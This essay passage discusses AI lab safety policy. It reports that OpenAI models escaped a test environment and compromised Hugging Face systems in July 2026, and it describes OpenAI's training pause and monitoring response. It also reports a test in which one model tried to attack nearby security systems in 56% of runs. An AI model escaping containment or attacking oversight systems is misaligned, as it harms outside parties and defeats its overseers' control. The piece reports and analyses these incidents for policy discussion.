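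In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. It also required stronger isolation for programs that models write and run, and expanded its monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors.

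OpenAI later used the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the incident to test whether models would attack nearby security systems instead of solving the assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but it comes from one type of test that OpenAI designed itself.

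OpenAI slowed down alone and accepted what it called great cost and delays to its research. That shows a lab can still act unilaterally, at least for a few weeks just after its own systems have caused an incident. It is weaker evidence that a lab would accept a long pause to prevent misuse by strangers. Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails prevent the kind of behavior that might require such a pause.

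One lab's precautions against losing control keep their value even if others take none. Suppose three labs each have an independent 2% chance per year of losing control of a model. The chance that at least one does in a given year is about 5.9%. If one lab eliminates its risk, the total falls to about 4.0%. Additional developers with dangerous models would raise the total, but it would still be lower than if that lab had not eliminated its risk.

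Google's framework reflects this distinction. Its factors for deciding how to deploy a model safely include the safeguards on other public models when the risk is misuse, but not when the risk comes from misaligned models or automated AI research. OpenAI's competitor clause doesn't make the same exception, although the company would struggle to show that weaker controls on its own model left the overall risk unchanged.

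Protecting the weights also still matters while the lab is ahead. Someone who steals them doesn't have to train a model, so a lab that relaxed its security because followers were only five months behind would risk losing even that lead.
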